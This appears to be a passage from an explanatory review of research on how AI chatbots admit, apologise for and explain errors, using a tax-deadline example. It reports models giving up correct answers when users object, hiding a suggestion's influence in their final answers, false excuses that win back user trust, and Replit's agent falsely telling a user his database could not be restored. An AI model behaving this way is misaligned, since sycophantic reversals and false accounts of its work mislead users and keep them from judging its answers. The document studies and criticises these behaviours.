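The training greatly reduced omissions in three of the four models, though two of them made more false attributions afterwards. It also helped when the model's answer agreed with the suggestion. Users most need the statement then, because they can see the agreement but can't tell whether the model would have given that answer anyway.

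Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning didn't have the same effect. After this training, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions in the reasoning it wrote before answering, but none in the final answer. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model much more open than its users found it.

The improvement also depended on what the training covered. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as the output of a search tool. In 32 of 50 sampled omissions, the fully trained version presented the influenced answer as its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take a statement of "none" as proof that nothing influenced the answer. They didn't test whether users act on the statements.

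These statements concern the source of an answer, not the cause of an error, but a similar test would work for explanations that blame missing context. "I didn't know you were filing for an S corporation" implies that the assistant would have answered March 16 if it had been given that fact. If it still answers April 15 in a new conversation that includes the fact, the missing fact wasn't the whole cause. Developers could run this test on thousands of questions and train the model on the results.

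### Models that give way when users object

A model can also admit an error it didn't make. In *Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023), Xie, Wang and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT "Are you sure?" cut its accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions from 67% to 22%. But they challenged only correct answers, so accuracy could not have risen.

Later experiments challenged models' wrong answers as well as their right ones. *PARROT* (2025) describes one, SycEval, in which models gave way about 58% of the time on mathematical and medical questions. They changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that, within a family of models, larger versions gave way under pressure up to 81% less often, and versions built for reasoning up to 22% less often.

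Whether objecting to an answer helps can depend on how much room the model has to reason in its reply. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) told small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each answer to a multiple-choice question. With a reply limit of 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

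The net effect of objecting to every answer is

change in accuracy = (share wrong × correction rate) − (share right × abandonment rate)

Qwen3-4B was initially right 66% of the time. When every answer was met with an objection, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6). If it had initially been right 90% of the time and these two rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have fallen by 7.9 points. But the rates may change with the questions. On an easier test, where Qwen3-4B was initially right 86% of the time, it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and objecting still helped.

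*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for conversational question answering. When challenged without new information, models abandoned correct answers but didn't fix wrong ones. The results may differ because a model can work through a multiple-choice question again, while more thought may not help it recall a fact it never learned. A tax deadline is closer to the second case, so the owner would do better to paste in the official calendar than to ask whether the assistant is sure.

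Models also differ widely in ways that averages don't show. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models by replaying the same conversations with and without a user's objection. On arithmetic problems where the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, and it often recalculated before doing so. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, giving up right answers more often by about 17 points. When Haiku didn't write out new calculations, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

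How readily a model gave way also depended on the form of the objection. On moral questions with no agreed right answer, the models that gave way most when the user stated the opposite view were not generally those that gave way most when the user only expressed doubt. GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38 points after a fairly confident opposing opinion but by only 5 after mild doubt. If the owner tells such a model "I think it's June 15" and it agrees, it may be responding more to the suggestion than to evidence about the date.

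An earlier explanation can make a wrong answer harder to correct. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 worked solutions containing a planted mistake, then had a user dispute the result. The objections moved it off the wrong answer 29 to 41 points less than when the conversation contained only the wrong number. This part of the experiment was small and covered mainly one model, but it suggests that asking for an explanation before objecting could sometimes make the objection less effective.

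### Apologies that leave the answer unchanged

A model can apologize without changing its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user challenge 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. About 33% of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. Users can therefore infer little from an apology about whether the answer has changed.

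The rate of apologies rose from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones, even though about 96% of the original answers to factual questions were right. Many of the apologies were evidently reactions to the user's tone rather than to errors.

GPT-5.2 dropped a claim altogether in 0.8% of replies, while an older, smaller DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The models deferred to an outside expert or source in 49% of replies giving legal advice but in only 6% of replies about facts. An owner who challenges a tax date is therefore unlikely to be referred to the official calendar, even though facts are often the easiest thing to check.

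### What an admission is worth

An assistant's admission of error is weaker evidence that it was wrong if it also admits errors often when it is right. Suppose that when the user objects, the assistant admits an error in 90% of the cases where it is wrong and 60% of those where it is right. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5.

Out of 100 answers, the assistant would admit to 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 48 of the 80 right ones. Only 18 of those 66 admissions would be true, or about 27%. In odds form, this is

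odds of error after admission = 0.20 / 0.80 × 1.5 = 0.375

which again gives 27%. The admission sounds decisive but raises the chance of error by only seven points.

The owner would learn more from a refusal to admit error. The assistant would stand by 2 of the wrong answers and 32 of the right ones, so the chance of error after a refusal would be about 6%. The table shows how these figures depend on the assistant's tendency to admit error.

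| Admits error when wrong | Admits error when right | Chance of error after an admission | Chance of error after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

In the earlier example of a $2 check and a $50 loss, the owner should check any answer with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. The owner should therefore look up the date whether the assistant admits error or keeps its answer, if it is the assistant that admits error in 60% of the cases where its answer is right.

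Ook Lee's measurements suggest that the figure of 60% is plausible. OLMo-2, one of the models in that experiment, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or an apology, although 59% of its original answers were correct. Even if it conceded every time it was wrong, it must also have conceded about 66% of the time when it was right, so the likelihood ratio was at most about 1.5.

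A changed answer can be better evidence of an error than a concession. Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.2. At those rates, if the first answer had a 20% chance of being wrong, a change would raise that chance to at least 44%, but it wouldn't show that the new answer is right.

The same reasoning applies to a model's statements about causes. Suppose a user's suggestions influence half of a model's answers. At the rates Zhou and colleagues measured, a statement by GPT-5 mini that a suggestion influenced its answer raises the chance that it did from 50% to only 52%. The same statement by the trained version of Qwen3-8B raises the chance to 86%. Those rates come from different sets of questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training can make such statements useful.

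### Whether a false excuse can be acceptable

In the weight-estimation experiment, explanations that blamed the data restored more reliance than those that blamed the tool. OwnYourAI describes external explanations, such as blaming the data, as "mitigating AI accountability". Such an explanation can restore reliance even if it is false, so a developer could train a chatbot to blame missing data simply because users then keep relying on it.

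The best argument for allowing false excuses is that they could bring people back to an accurate AI they had abandoned after one bad mistake. But to justify the falsehood, the developer would have to know how accurate the AI was, and could tell users that instead. "I get about 95% of these right, and I got this one wrong" might bring people back without deceiving them. It may work less well than an excuse, but the developer would need evidence of this before claiming the lie was necessary.

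A false excuse also gives users the wrong thing to fix. An owner who hears "you didn't tell me about the S corporation" may spend time supplying a fact the assistant already had. False claims about what a system can do may be worse, as when Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database.

A true excuse can also mislead, for instance if an AI says that its data contained no similar images but doesn't add that they are still missing.

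### Whether chatbot apologies are empty

Magnus and colleagues object to chatbot apologies even when they are factually correct. Besides the familiar objection that chatbots lack the necessary beliefs and intentions, they argue that chatbots lack the moral agency to take responsibility and commit to doing better. Chatbots also apologise because a user has complained, whether or not the complaint has any basis. In one of the paper's examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" before the user had said what the question was.

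Magnus and colleagues reject the argument that users can benefit from treating a chatbot's words as an apology even if it can't really make one. They accept a similar argument for factual statements, but they argue that a user who pretends a chatbot is sorry learns only about an imaginary chatbot and nothing about the world.

Their distinction also helps sort explanations. "The question didn't say which return you meant" describes the conversation, which the owner can check by scrolling up. "I was careless" describes a state of mind the chatbot may not have, and gives the owner nothing to check. The argument about emptiness is therefore stronger against confessions of carelessness, panic or bias than against explanations that identify a missing fact.

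A review by Harland and colleagues takes a more favourable view, arguing that apologies can help people and AI systems recover when the system doesn't behave as people want. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also co-wrote *Who's Sorry Now*, which studied which apologies users prefer. These positions are consistent because an apology can be morally empty and still affect the person who reads it.

Magnus and colleagues also concede that a chatbot's apologies could become informative. It might apologise more strongly for more serious mistakes, refuse to apologise when it hadn't made one, and warn users not to give it tasks it couldn't do reliably. In the tax example, the rate of false admissions would fall from 60% towards zero. The chatbot's apology would then give the owner a good reason to check the date, even though the chatbot still wouldn't feel remorse.

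### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidance generally favours honesty over reassuring excuses. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes wrong assumptions about what the user wants from mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood. The model should avoid wrong assumptions by asking clarifying questions where appropriate, and reduce the harm from mistakes in execution by expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

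This is close to the difference between misunderstandings and other errors, but the advice is mainly about preventing errors and limiting their harm, not explaining them afterwards. Clarifying questions may also have a drawback, since people in *Is That Clear?* seemed to notice fewer errors after the model had asked some. Under an earlier version of the Model Spec, from February 2025, the assistant should not agree to everything and may politely push back against requests that go against the user's interests. Standing by a correct date when the owner disputes it would be similar.

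Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have and plays a central part in their training. An online summary of the same title lists its standards of honesty as being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice", which usually means avoiding a clear answer for fear of disagreement.

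Under these standards, a chatbot shouldn't give a false excuse for an error, even if the excuse would get users to rely on it again in cases where that helps them. A model that often confesses to errors in correct answers would be poorly calibrated, because calibration means matching confidence to the evidence. Dropping a correct answer just to placate a user would probably count as epistemic cowardice.

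These standards are harder to apply to the causes of errors, because a model may be unable to identify why it gave a wrong answer. Its explanation can still be truthful if it separates what is visible in the conversation from guesses. The tax assistant could write, "April 15 is the deadline for a personal return, and you didn't say which return you meant. That may be why I got it wrong, but I can't be sure." The owner would then know to specify the return and would have a reason to check the next date the assistant gives.

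Written standards don't guarantee such behaviour. In the arithmetic experiment, Sonnet 4.6 mostly corrected itself under pressure while Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in, although both are Anthropic models. Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, before the constitution appeared, so comparing the two can't establish whether the constitution made a difference. Anthropic could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the passages on honesty, then comparing how often each admits to errors it didn't make.
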